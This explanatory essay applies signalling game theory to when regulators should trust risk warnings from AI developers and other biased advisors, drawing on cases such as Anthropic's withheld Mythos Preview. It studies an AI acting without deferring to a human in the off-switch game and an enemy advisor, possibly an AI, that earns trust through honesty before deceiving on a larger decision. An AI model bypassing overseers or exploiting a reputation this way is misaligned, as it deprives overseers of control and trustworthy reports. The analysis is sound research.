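# When an overseer should trust risk warnings from an advisor whose interests differ

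## The overseer's problem and what it means for a warning to carry information

Someone who must decide whether to halt a dangerous activity usually knows less about it than the people who carry it out. A drug regulator learns about a new medicine largely from the firm that wants to sell it, and a town council learns about a dam from the engineers who run it. These people tend to have a stake in the decision, so the decision-maker has to judge whether to trust their warnings as well as how serious the danger is. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled this problem as a game in which one player has the information and another makes the decision. Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) now face it in practice, because the developers of the most capable systems know more than anyone else about what those systems can do.

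In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, that it made this decision because of a large increase in capabilities. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and was briefing the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Commerce Department on the risks and benefits.

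An official at one of those agencies would have had some reason to believe the company, because holding a product back normally loses sales. But Anthropic's head of red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, which makes the sacrifice look smaller. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares. Karpf made this point while granting, at least for argument's sake, that Amodei's concern was genuine.

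In the April briefings, the official is the *overseer*, the person or body that receives the message and makes the decision. The company is the *advisor*, the better-informed party that sends the message. An employee, a campaigner or an AI system can also be an advisor. Game theorists call the overseer the receiver and the advisor the sender. A *warning* is a message that the danger is high enough to justify stopping or taking precautions. If an advisor could have warned but stayed silent, that silence is also a message. The advisor's *bias* is the gap between the decision it wants and the one the overseer would want if both knew the facts.

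### When stopping is worth its cost

Suppose that stopping costs C, whether or not the danger turns out to be real, and that it averts a loss L that a disaster would otherwise cause. If the probability of disaster is p, going ahead costs pL on average and stopping costs C. Stopping is the cheaper course when pL > C, which is to say when

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the overseer's *stopping threshold*. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when to issue a storm warning, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, for a total of $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each causes a $600 loss. The threshold is $60/$600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely.

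The rule assumes that stopping averts the whole loss; if it averts only half, the threshold doubles. It also minimizes only the average loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with a C/L of 10%. The average loss was lowest when the forecasting system raised a false alarm on 8% of the harmless days, but a rate of 23% was best for limiting the rare, very large monthly losses. An overseer who faces a possible catastrophe may well care more about limiting those extreme losses, and would then want warnings at probabilities below C/L.

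An overseer and an advisor can agree on every fact and still have different thresholds for how probable a disaster must be to justify a delay. Suppose delaying a product would do the public 5 units of harm and a disaster would do 100, so the overseer's threshold is 5%. The company advising the overseer would lose 20 units from the delay and bear only 40 units of the disaster's harm, so its threshold is 50%. If the company's tests put the probability of disaster at 20%, the overseer would want to delay and the company would want to go ahead. At 2% both would go ahead, and at 70% both would delay. A campaigner who gives no weight to the product's benefits has the opposite bias and would want a delay at probabilities the overseer would accept.

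### How far a warning should move the overseer

How informative a warning is depends on how often the same advisor would send it when there is no danger. The *likelihood ratio* of a message is how often the advisor sends it when the danger is real, divided by how often the advisor sends it when there is no danger. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the overseer multiplies the odds of danger before the message by this ratio to get the odds after it.

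Suppose an overseer believes, before hearing any warning, that 5% of systems like the one in question are dangerous. An alarmist advisor warns about 95% of dangerous systems and 50% of safe ones, while a reluctant advisor warns about 40% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones. Among 2,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. The alarmist warns about 95 dangerous systems and 950 safe ones, so about 9% of its warnings are right. The reluctant advisor warns about 40 dangerous systems and 38 safe ones, so about 51% of its warnings are right.

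| Advisor | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability of danger after a warning | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist (warns in 95% of dangerous and 50% of safe cases) | 1.9 | 9% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Reluctant (warns in 40% of dangerous and 2% of safe cases) | 20 | 51% | 0.61 | 3% |

If the threshold C/L is 10%, the overseer lets systems go ahead by default, since the 5% prior probability of danger is below it. The alarmist's warning raises the probability to 9%, which is still too low to change the decision, while the reluctant advisor's warning raises it well above the threshold. Stephenson shows that acting on warnings beats never acting only if their likelihood ratio exceeds C/(L − C) multiplied by the prior odds against danger, which is 2.1 here. An overseer who obeyed the alarmist anyway would lose an average of 5.5% of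 L per system, slightly more than the 5% lost by ignoring all warnings. Obeying the reluctant advisor reduces the loss to 3.4%.

Now suppose the loss from a disaster is five times as large, so that C/L falls to 2%. The overseer then stops by default, and a message is useful only if it brings the probability of disaster below 2%. The alarmist's silence cuts the probability to 0.5%, so the overseer can go ahead. The reluctant advisor's silence leaves it at 3%, so the overseer should still stop. The same overseer can therefore sensibly rely on the alarmist's silence while disregarding the alarmist's warnings, and do the reverse with the reluctant advisor. Whether to trust an advisor depends on which message the advisor sends and what decision the overseer faces.

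In a case like Anthropic's, nobody outside the company knows the two rates. A developer that loses revenue with every delay is likely to behave like the reluctant advisor, but one that gains attention from alarming announcements, or would benefit from rules that burden its rivals more, may become more like the alarmist.

The rates can also shift once the overseer starts to act on them. An advisor who wants the activity stopped, and who notices that every warning stops it, has a reason to warn more often. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither party gains by changing its own, given the other's. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, start with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The sexton of a Boston church signals British troop movements to Paul Revere by hanging no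 lantern, one or two. Both want Revere to respond correctly, and in one equilibrium he does. In another, the sexton hangs lanterns at random and Revere ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, since Revere would ignore even a meaningful signal. This second equilibrium is called *babbling*. The messages carry no information about the facts, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the overseer is right to ignore them. Babbling is possible even between allies, and a conflict of interest makes it harder to avoid, although Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding model of the field, showed that a biased advisor can still convey coarse information.

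### Talk, evidence and commitment

How much a biased advisor reveals depends heavily on the kind of message it can send. *Cheap talk* can be sent freely, binds no one, and gives the overseer nothing to check. *Verifiable evidence* is information the advisor can withhold but not fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) says that most theoretical work on direct communication assumes one or the other. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a reporting or decision rule before the facts are known. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) combines all three in one stop-or-go model, where the overseer acts once the probability passes a threshold and the advisor wants action whatever the facts.

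The cases turn out differently with the figures from the example above. The prior is still 5% and the threshold is still 10%, and the advisor gains from every stop.

With cheap talk, if a message made the overseer stop, the advisor would send it whether the case was safe or dangerous. The message's likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the probability of danger would stay at 5% and the overseer would not stop. The only equilibrium is therefore babbling, in which messages carry no information.

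With verifiable evidence, the advisor can prove that a system is dangerous if, and only if, it is. It always shows this proof, so the overseer stops exactly the 5% of systems that are dangerous. An advisor who wants the release to go ahead would instead show proof of safety whenever it had some, so the overseer should grow suspicious when the advisor shows none.

Now suppose the advisor can commit publicly, before examining the system, to a rule for issuing warnings. Its best rule is to warn in every dangerous case and in about 47% of safe ones, because this makes the probability of danger after a warning exactly 10%, just high enough for the overseer to be willing to stop. The warnings carry information and change decisions, but they leave the overseer no better off. It stops half of all systems, for an average loss of 5% of L per system, the same as if it never stopped any. With verifiable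 evidence and no commitment, the average loss was 0.5% of L.

How useful a fixed reporting rule is to the overseer therefore depends on what the rule says and who wrote it. In the model of Fréchette and colleagues, more commitment makes unverifiable messages more informative but verifiable ones less so. An advisor who can commit to a rule may promise to withhold proof of safety in some of the safe cases, and the overseer then has to treat silence as a possible sign of danger.

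Real warnings mix these elements. A company's statement that its model is too dangerous to release is talk. A security flaw that the model found is evidence, because the people who maintain the software can check it. Axios reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. A published rule that a given test result blocks release would be a commitment. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation for the whole industry. He also said that Anthropic was delaying another release and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company gives something up by delaying, so the delay is more than talk. But Anthropic itself judges whether its progress is satisfactory,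 so the condition for extending the delay binds it very little.

### Error and dishonesty

A false alarm does not show that the advisor lied. A shepherd boy who shouts whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10% is serving the village well, and Roulston and Smith note that as many as 90% of his warnings could be false even if his probabilities were perfectly accurate. On this reading, the villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms on an honest advisor whose threshold for warning matched their own interests.

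Misses are just as ambiguous. The reluctant advisor fails to warn about 60% of dangerous systems. Its tests may be poor. It may see the danger but sincerely think the risk is worth taking, because its threshold is higher than the overseer's. Or it may hide the danger because it knows the overseer would want to stop. The reason doesn't change the calculation for a single message, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the rates.

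What the overseer should do next depends heavily on whether a bad warning comes from error, deceit or a different threshold for warning. Better tests can correct error but not deceit. If the thresholds differ, the overseer can ask for a probability instead of a recommendation. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to give probabilities, so that the forecaster estimates the risk and the user decides what to do. This works as long as the advisor reports the probability honestly, but a biased advisor has a motive to distort it. Honest errors also tend to stay the same when the overseer changes policy, whereas a strategic advisor adapts. A good record from a period when nobody acted on the warnings may therefore not last once they have consequences.

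### Where the two rates come from

To use this arithmetic, an overseer needs to know how often the advisor warns in dangerous cases and how often in safe ones, and each kind of evidence supplies only part of that. Game theory gives the rates that rational, self-interested parties would settle on. As Blume and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't determine which equilibrium people reach or whether they reach one at all. Laboratory experiments help here because the experimenter sets the true state and can count every false alarm and every miss. But the stakes are modest sums of money, and according to the survey, such designs leave out many of the moral and psychological motives that affect honesty. Experiments with AI advisors can test the same system on the same choice thousands of times under different incentives, but the resulting rates are specific to the models and instructions used and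 may not carry over to the next model.

Field records come from situations with real stakes, and they work best for hazards like storms, which arrive whether or not anyone prepares. When a warning stops the dangerous activity itself, nobody learns whether the disaster would have happened. Case reports about AI companies and their employees can show what people lost by giving a warning, but they mostly start from warnings that somebody sent, so they provide little evidence of how many people in the same position kept quiet. Laws and proposed laws specify what developers must disclose and to whom, but finding out whether the disclosures are true requires an inspection.

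## Theory: unverifiable warnings when the advisor's bias is known

An overseer that cannot check anything the advisor says, but knows exactly how their interests differ, can work out when the advisor would choose to warn and interpret the warning accordingly. Game theory gives fairly definite answers about when to trust such warnings, but those answers change if the overseer is unsure what the advisor wants.

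### Stop or proceed

An advisor learns the probability p that an activity will end in disaster. The overseer knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its starting estimate is 0.5. The overseer prefers to stop the activity if p is above r, the advisor prefers to stop it if p is above s, and both know both thresholds. The advisor warns or stays silent, and the overseer then decides whether to stop the activity.

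If the overseer follows the messages, the advisor warns whenever p is above s and stays silent otherwise. If the advisor could instead report any percentage, it would report whichever one produced the decision it wanted, so the overseer would still learn only whether p was above s.

After a warning, then, p lies between s and 1, with an average of (1 + s)/2. The overseer obeys if this average is at least r, which requires s ≥ 2r − 1. After silence, p lies between 0 and s, with an average of s/2. The overseer goes ahead if this is no more than r, which requires s ≤ 2r. The overseer therefore obeys warnings and believes silence only if

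2r − 1 ≤ s ≤ 2r.

An overseer with r = 0.8 stops only if it thinks disaster is quite likely, so a warning will stop it only if the advisor's threshold is at least 0.6. A warning from a campaigner with s = 0.3 raises the overseer's estimate from 0.5 to just 0.65, and the overseer goes ahead anyway. Even if the campaigner knows that p is 0.95, it can't convey this credibly, because it would say the same thing if p were 0.35.

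A warning from a company with s = 0.9 raises the same overseer's estimate to 0.95, so the overseer stops, and silence lowers the estimate to 0.45, so the overseer goes ahead. The company stays silent when p is between 0.8 and 0.9, where the overseer would want to stop, but its advice is still worth following.

Suppose a disaster would be so harmful that r = 0.2. The advisor's threshold can then be at most 0.4, and a company with s = 0.6 exceeds that. Its silence lowers the overseer's estimate of p only to 0.3, so the overseer stops whatever the company says. This hurts the company too. When p is 0.05, both would like to proceed, but the overseer stops because it knows the company would also be silent at 0.5.

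In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) found the same kind of limit in a game where a policy-maker who leans towards a new project consults an advisor. If the advisor is too strongly opposed to the project, the policy-maker ignores the advice and goes ahead.

### How much precaution to take

Crawford and Sobel's model covers decisions that are a matter of degree, such as how long to delay a product or how many safeguards to require. In its standard version, the advisor observes a level of danger x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the overseer chooses a level of precaution a. The overseer's payoff is −(a − x)², so the overseer wants the precaution to match the danger. The advisor's payoff is −(a − x − b)², so the advisor wants b more precaution than the overseer does, and is an alarmist if b is positive.

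The advisor cannot reveal x exactly in equilibrium. If it did, the overseer would set a equal to x. With b = 0.12, an advisor who saw a danger of 0.5 would then do better by sending the message that stands for 0.62. If the overseer discounted every report by 0.12, the advisor would add 0.24. The same problem arises with any exact code, because an advisor who sees 0.5 prefers to send whichever message the overseer reads as 0.62.

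Coarser messages can survive. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the advisor in effect divides the range of x into intervals and reports only which interval x is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and replaced it with a correct one, so the theorem stands.)

The lengths of the intervals follow from what the advisor does at a boundary. Suppose one interval runs from t₀ to t₁ and the next from t₁ to t₂. The overseer's best response to each message is the midpoint of the interval, (t₀ + t₁)/2 or (t₁ + t₂)/2. An advisor who sees a danger of exactly t₁ must be indifferent between these two responses. If it preferred the higher one, it would still prefer it slightly below the boundary and would send the wrong message there. Its ideal precaution, t₁ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two responses:

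t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4.

Rearranging this gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. So

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

With N intervals and a bias of b, the shortest interval has positive length only if N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The largest possible number of intervals is therefore −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. If the bias is 0.25 or more, there can be only one interval, so the advisor's warnings carry no information (babbling).

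In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated the finest division for several levels of bias, to use as a benchmark for language models. The last row of the table follows from the same formulas.

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Boundaries between them | Overseer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
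| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With b = 0.12 there are two intervals. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the advisor can report only that the danger is between 0 and 0.26 or that it is between 0.26 and 1. The overseer sets a precaution of 0.13 after the low report and 0.63 after the high one. At the boundary the advisor would like a precaution of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of these.

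An alarmist's reassurance is therefore more precise than its alarm. After the low report, the overseer's response is wrong by at most 0.13, while after the high report it can be wrong by 0.37. The alarm's vagueness keeps the alarmist honest. If the overseer responded to an alarm with a moderate 0.4, an advisor who saw a danger of 0.2 and wanted a precaution of 0.32 would raise the alarm too. The actual response of 0.63 is so much stronger than this advisor wants that the advisor prefers to admit the danger is low.

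The reverse holds when the advisor wants less precaution than the overseer. With a bias of −0.12, the two intervals run from 0 to 0.74 and from 0.74 to 1, so an alarm from a company reluctant to take precautions is more precise than its reassurance.

The advisor gains nothing on average from a known bias. The alarmist with b = 0.12 would like an average precaution of 0.62, but the overseer allows for the bias and the average stays at 0.5. The advisor also loses from being vague. Its average loss is the overseer's loss plus b², or about 0.050, whereas it would lose only 0.014 if it could commit to telling the whole truth. Both therefore have a reason to look for arrangements that would make the advisor's reports more believable.

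### The same incentives allow several equilibria

Blume and colleagues explain that there is also an equilibrium for every number of intervals smaller than the maximum, down to a single interval, where the overseer ignores the advisor. With b = 0.04, the overseer's average squared error is 0.083 with one interval, 0.022 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four. Distinguishing only low danger from high removes almost three-quarters of the error, and adding the fourth interval hardly reduces it further.

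Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals. They showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer this equilibrium before the advisor learns the facts, and argued that this makes it a natural choice. In that equilibrium, the overseer does better the closer the advisor's preferences are to its own. Letterie and Swank gave a different argument against babbling in the stop-or-proceed game. If there is even a tiny chance that the policy-maker will follow the advice, the advisor has a reason to give it sincerely, which gives the policy-maker a reason to listen.

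Neither argument determines what the two parties' words mean. A regulator and a company may both see that two intervals are possible but disagree about whether "serious concern" refers to the upper one. Blume and colleagues point out that messages have no obviously natural use when interests conflict, which is one reason to test the model on people.

The economist Joseph Farrell proposed that an equilibrium should survive even when the advisor can make a new statement that the overseer takes at its plain meaning. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) notes that every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model fails this test. The intervals are therefore best read as the most that a biased advisor could convey in a stable way. Real advisors and overseers may not reach that limit, or may not be in equilibrium at all.

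### Why an overseer might choose a biased advisor

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision-maker that receives imperfect advice may do better to consult advisors who share its inclination, even if their advice is no cheaper and the bias has no value in itself. This challenges the common assumption that a good advisor is neutral.

The stop-or-proceed game shows why. The overseer with r = 0.8 is inclined to proceed. An advisor with s = 0.5 has no inclination either way, but its warning raises the overseer's estimate only to 0.75, too low to change the decision. The company with s = 0.9 is strongly inclined to proceed, so its warning persuades the overseer to stop. The company warns because the danger is so great that even the company would rather stop, so the warning is not against its interest, although people often describe such warnings that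 way.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. If an advisor known to favour a policy recommends against it, this tells the leader more clearly that the policy may be harmful than a neutral advisor's objection would. Myers argued that such advice matters most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes, and illustrated the argument with three historical cases. These can show the mechanism at work, but they are too few to establish how often an advisor who favours a bad policy recommends it anyway.

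A biased advisor's advantage is also limited within the theory. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 100 units and stopping causes a loss of 80, so r = 0.8. Always going ahead leads to an average loss of 50 units. The table shows how much different advisors reduce the overseer's loss.

| Advisor's threshold s | How often the advisor warns | Overseer's estimate after a warning | Overseer's average loss |
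|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 (ignored) | 50.0 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.85 | 48.5 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.90 | 48.0 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.95 | 48.5 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.995 | 49.8 |

The best advisor is the one whose threshold equals the overseer's, as Letterie and Swank found in their version of the game. An advisor more inclined to proceed than the overseer gives more convincing but less frequent warnings. At a threshold of 0.99, the warnings are almost conclusive but of little use, because the advisor stays silent in nearly every case the overseer would want to hear about. The advisor at 0.9 is better than the neutral one at 0.5 only because its threshold is closer to the overseer's 0.8.

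For an overseer with r = 0.2, who would stop by default, the opposite bias is helpful, because an alarmist's silence can reassure the overseer enough to proceed. A regulator worried about a catastrophe may therefore learn more from a critic who raises no objection than from a developer who gives a warning.

An overseer may still have reason to choose an advisor with a different threshold, for example if it needs to persuade someone else. In the second half of their paper, Letterie and Swank add a parliament that must approve the project and is likely to be sceptical. If parliament's opposition may be strong enough, the policy-maker does best to choose an advisor less keen on the project than itself, because that advisor's approval will carry more weight with parliament, even though the policy-maker loses some useful information.

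The advisor may also have to gather the information first. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares a contrarian, who is biased against the decision that the decision-maker would make without advice, with an advisor biased towards it. If an advisor can acquire only coarse information, the contrarian acquires more on average and is the better choice. If the advisor is fully informed or can easily obtain detailed information, which advisor is better depends on the decision-maker's prior beliefs. When the distribution of those beliefs is symmetric, the contrarian is better if it has two peaks, and the advisor who shares the decision-maker's inclination is better if it has one.

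The best-informed advisor is often also the most biased. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) studied a leader who can consult an aligned advisor, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed advisor's bias grows, a leader who consulted both may drop the aligned advisor, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed advisor. Adding an aligned advisor can therefore make a better-informed one less honest, so an overseer cannot judge its advisors one at a time.

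### Advisors who want the same decision whatever the facts

Some advisors want a technology stopped however safe it is, or sold however dangerous it is. An overseer who can only stop or proceed learns nothing from these advisors' unverifiable claims about risk.

The result is different if the overseer has more than two options. Suppose a company wants to release two products, A and B. There is a 35% chance that only A has a fatal flaw, a 35% chance that only B has one, and a 30% chance that neither does. Releasing a flawed product causes a loss of 100 units and withholding a product causes a loss of 60, so the overseer withholds a product only if it is more than 60% likely to be flawed. Without advice, the overseer releases both, for an average loss of 70.

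A campaigner knows the truth and wants a product withheld, but doesn't care which. It has nothing to gain by naming the wrong one, so it names the flawed product if there is one and a random product otherwise. The product it names is flawed 70% of the time, and the overseer withholds it. The overseer's average loss falls to 60, even though the campaigner's motive has nothing to do with safety.

This works very well for the campaigner, which always gets a product withheld, whereas an overseer who knew all the facts would withhold one only 70% of the time and would lose only 42. As Aybas and Callander summarize the literature, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) and Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) showed more generally how advisors whose preferences don't depend on the facts can have influence. The result requires that the advisor never prefer a compromise between two decisions to both of those decisions.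 In some such cases the advisor ends up better off, and the overseer worse off, than if all the facts were known.

An overseer can therefore reasonably discount a campaigner's claim that something is dangerous but still use their view of which danger is worse. But the example assumes that the campaigner is indifferent between the products. A campaigner with a grudge against A would name A every time, so the overseer could not rely on the answer.

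### Complex decisions favour the expert

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisor knows one number that the overseer doesn't. If the advisor recommended the level of precaution it prefers, the overseer could subtract the advisor's bias, b, to find the level that the overseer prefers. Aybas and Callander argue that expertise seldom works like this. A doctor's recommendation doesn't tell the patient what would happen under every other treatment, so a patient who suspects the doctor of bias can't work out which other treatment to choose.

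Aybas and Callander model the outcome as varying irregularly from one possible action to the next, along a random path with a known average slope. The expert knows the whole path. The decision-maker knows only the slope, how irregular the path is and the outcome of the status quo. The decision-maker wants an outcome of 0 and the expert wants b. In the equilibrium they identify, the expert recommends an action that produces exactly b and the decision-maker accepts it, so the expert gets the same outcome as if it made the decision itself.

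A simplified calculation shows why the decision-maker accepts. Suppose a company recommends safeguards that would leave the outcome 0.2 away from the overseer's ideal, a squared error of 0.04. The overseer could change the plan so that the outcome would match its ideal on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 and therefore an expected squared error of 0.09. The overseer has a smaller expected error if it accepts the plan, even though it knows the plan is biased.

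The expert's advantage depends on how much the recommendation reveals about the alternatives. If the overseer can infer too much about them, it can adjust the plan towards its own ideal, and the equilibrium breaks down. If the recommendation reveals as little as possible, the equilibrium exists only when the bias is small, so this isn't always best for the expert. The equilibrium can exist with a larger bias if the recommendation reveals somewhat more, in a way that makes the alternatives look worse.

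Except in a degenerate case, the expert's preferred outcome must also be better for the decision-maker than the status quo. An overseer that can keep a product off the market can fall back on the status quo, so it needn't accept a plan it expects to be worse than no release. But if the company's plan is better than no release, the overseer may have to accept it along with the company's bias.

Unlike the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model, this one also passes Farrell's test, because the expert already gets what it wants and would gain nothing from a new statement. An overseer facing a complicated choice may therefore receive clear advice, be right to follow it, and still have little control over the result.

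### Limited communication when interests coincide

Poor communication can affect decisions even without a conflict of interest. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI and a human who receive the same payoff from every outcome. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to allow the action. In an earlier version of the game, where the human knew everything the AI knew, the AI could always wait without loss. In this version, each can have private information.

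In one of their examples, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. On version 1.0, the legacy code is worth 3 and the modern code is worth −5 because it crashes the computer. On version 2.0, the legacy code is worth −1 and the modern code is worth 5. Not running the code is worth 0.

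If the AI always waits and the two cannot talk, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, because a mistake with legacy code does little harm and the human no longer refuses it on version 1.0. The human can also infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern.

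If the AI can say which code it has, it can always wait. The human then runs the code only when it is compatible with the computer, and the average payoff is 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers to the human.

More communication doesn't always bring more deference, though. Garber and colleagues show that adding one possible message can turn an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does. The next example adapts their construction, changing one payoff to avoid a tie. The AI sees whether the code is of type X, Y or Z, and the human sees which of four machines it will run on. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is again worth 0.

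| Machine | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI cannot send messages, its best policy is always to wait. The human then agrees only on machine 4, and the average payoff is 5. With two messages, the best arrangement is to use one for X and the other for Y, and to run Z without asking, which gives an average of 6.58. If the AI also waited with Z, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the average would be 6.5. With three messages, the AI can identify all three types and go back to always waiting, for an average of 6.92.

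The AI bypasses the human in a third of cases when it has two messages, but never when it has none or three. Both parties prefer two messages to none. An overseer who sees an AI system act without asking therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the system's aims differ from the overseer's. The overseer also cannot assume that giving the system a somewhat better way to report will make it defer more.

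These results assume a perfectly rational human and a single round of play, and they ignore the value of the human's time. Garber and colleagues also caution that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. A human who values keeping control for its own sake may still reject an arrangement that maximizes the payoff by letting the AI act alone.

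## Theory: when the overseer does not know the advisor's interests

In the games so far, the overseer knew the advisor's bias and could allow for it. It can't do this when a warning comes from an unfamiliar company, or from an AI system whose training may have gone wrong, because the advisor might share the overseer's aims or might be working against them. The overseer can study the advisor's record, or adopt a rule that limits the damage if the advisor is hostile.

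### Good records and large decisions

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to be accurate for a while. At some point the enemy may gain more by using this reputation to deceive.

A simplified example with two decisions shows why the stakes matter. In each, danger and safety are equally likely, and the advisor knows which it is. The overseer chooses a level of precaution from 0, which is right if there is no danger, to 1, which is right if there is. Its loss is the squared error times the decision's importance. The advisor is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the overseer loses. The overseer is initially 80% sure that the advisor is a friend,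 and it learns whether the first message was true before making the second decision.

Suppose the overseer expects the truth the first time. If the enemy lies, it causes an error of 1, but the overseer then ignores the second message and chooses 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If the enemy tells the truth, it does no harm the first time. The overseer remains 80% sure of the advisor and chooses a value 0.2 away from the second message, so a lie then causes a squared error of 0.8², or 0.64. If the second decision is k times as important as the first, the enemy prefers to tell the truth first when 0.64k > 1 + 0.25k, or when k is above about 2.6. For smaller k, the enemy lies at least some of the time.

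| Importance of the second decision relative to the first | How often an enemy tells the truth the first time | Overseer's probability of a friend after a true first message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 96% |
| 2 | 77% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |

When the second decision is three times as important, friends and enemies have identical records, so the overseer learns nothing from a true message. A company that has accurately reported minor faults for years has mainly shown that it is reliable about minor faults. An overseer learns more from occasions when the advisor could have gained a lot by lying and had no bigger opportunity to wait for.

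The example assumes that the enemy knows a bigger decision is coming and that the overseer can recognize a lie afterwards. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) studied a similar game in which the advisor's information is imperfect, so a false message may be an honest mistake. There too, an enemy sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes exploits that reputation.

### Why a well-meaning advisor may withhold a warning

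Sobel assumes that the friend tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked what a friend would choose to say if it cared about being believed in future. In Morris's model, the good advisor has exactly the same preferences as the overseer. The bad advisor is biased in one direction, like a campaigner who wants as much precaution as possible whatever the facts, rather than an enemy who wants every decision to be wrong. Both receive a signal of danger or safety that is right with a known probability, and the overseer later learns the truth.

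Suppose the signal is right 75% of the time, good and bad advisors are equally common, and the bad one always warns. If the good advisor reports its signal honestly, Bayes' rule gives the overseer's new probability that the advisor is good:

| Message | The danger proves real | The danger proves absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 43% | 20% |
| No warning | 100% | 100% |

When an advisor gives a warning that proves correct, the overseer's estimate of the probability that the advisor is good falls from 50% to 43%, because bad advisors give correct warnings even more often than good ones do. When an advisor wrongly stays silent, the estimate rises to 100%. A good advisor therefore has to weigh improving the current decision against being listened to later. With these figures, it warns honestly as long as later decisions are less than about twelve times as important as the current one. Above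 that level, it prefers to suppress at least some of its warnings.

This concern for reputation is self-defeating. As the good advisor warns less often, a warning becomes stronger evidence of a bad advisor, which gives the bad advisor a reason to warn less too. Silence then becomes weak evidence about the danger, so the good advisor loses less by staying silent when it should have warned. Morris proved that if the future is important enough relative to the present, the advisor's messages convey no information. This happens even though the good advisor cares only about helping the overseer.

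The overseer may still gain from tracking advisors' reputations, because it learns which advisors to trust and bad advisors may moderate their advice. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from warnings that good advisors suppress. Good advisors suppress warnings only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so one with an overwhelmingly important warning should still give it. They are more likely to suppress lesser warnings, which might have allowed an earlier and easier response.

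The effect reverses if the overseer suspects a bias towards going ahead. A developer that believes its product is safe may then exaggerate the danger to avoid looking reckless. An overseer can't tell which messages an advisor's concern for its reputation will distort until it knows which bias people suspect.

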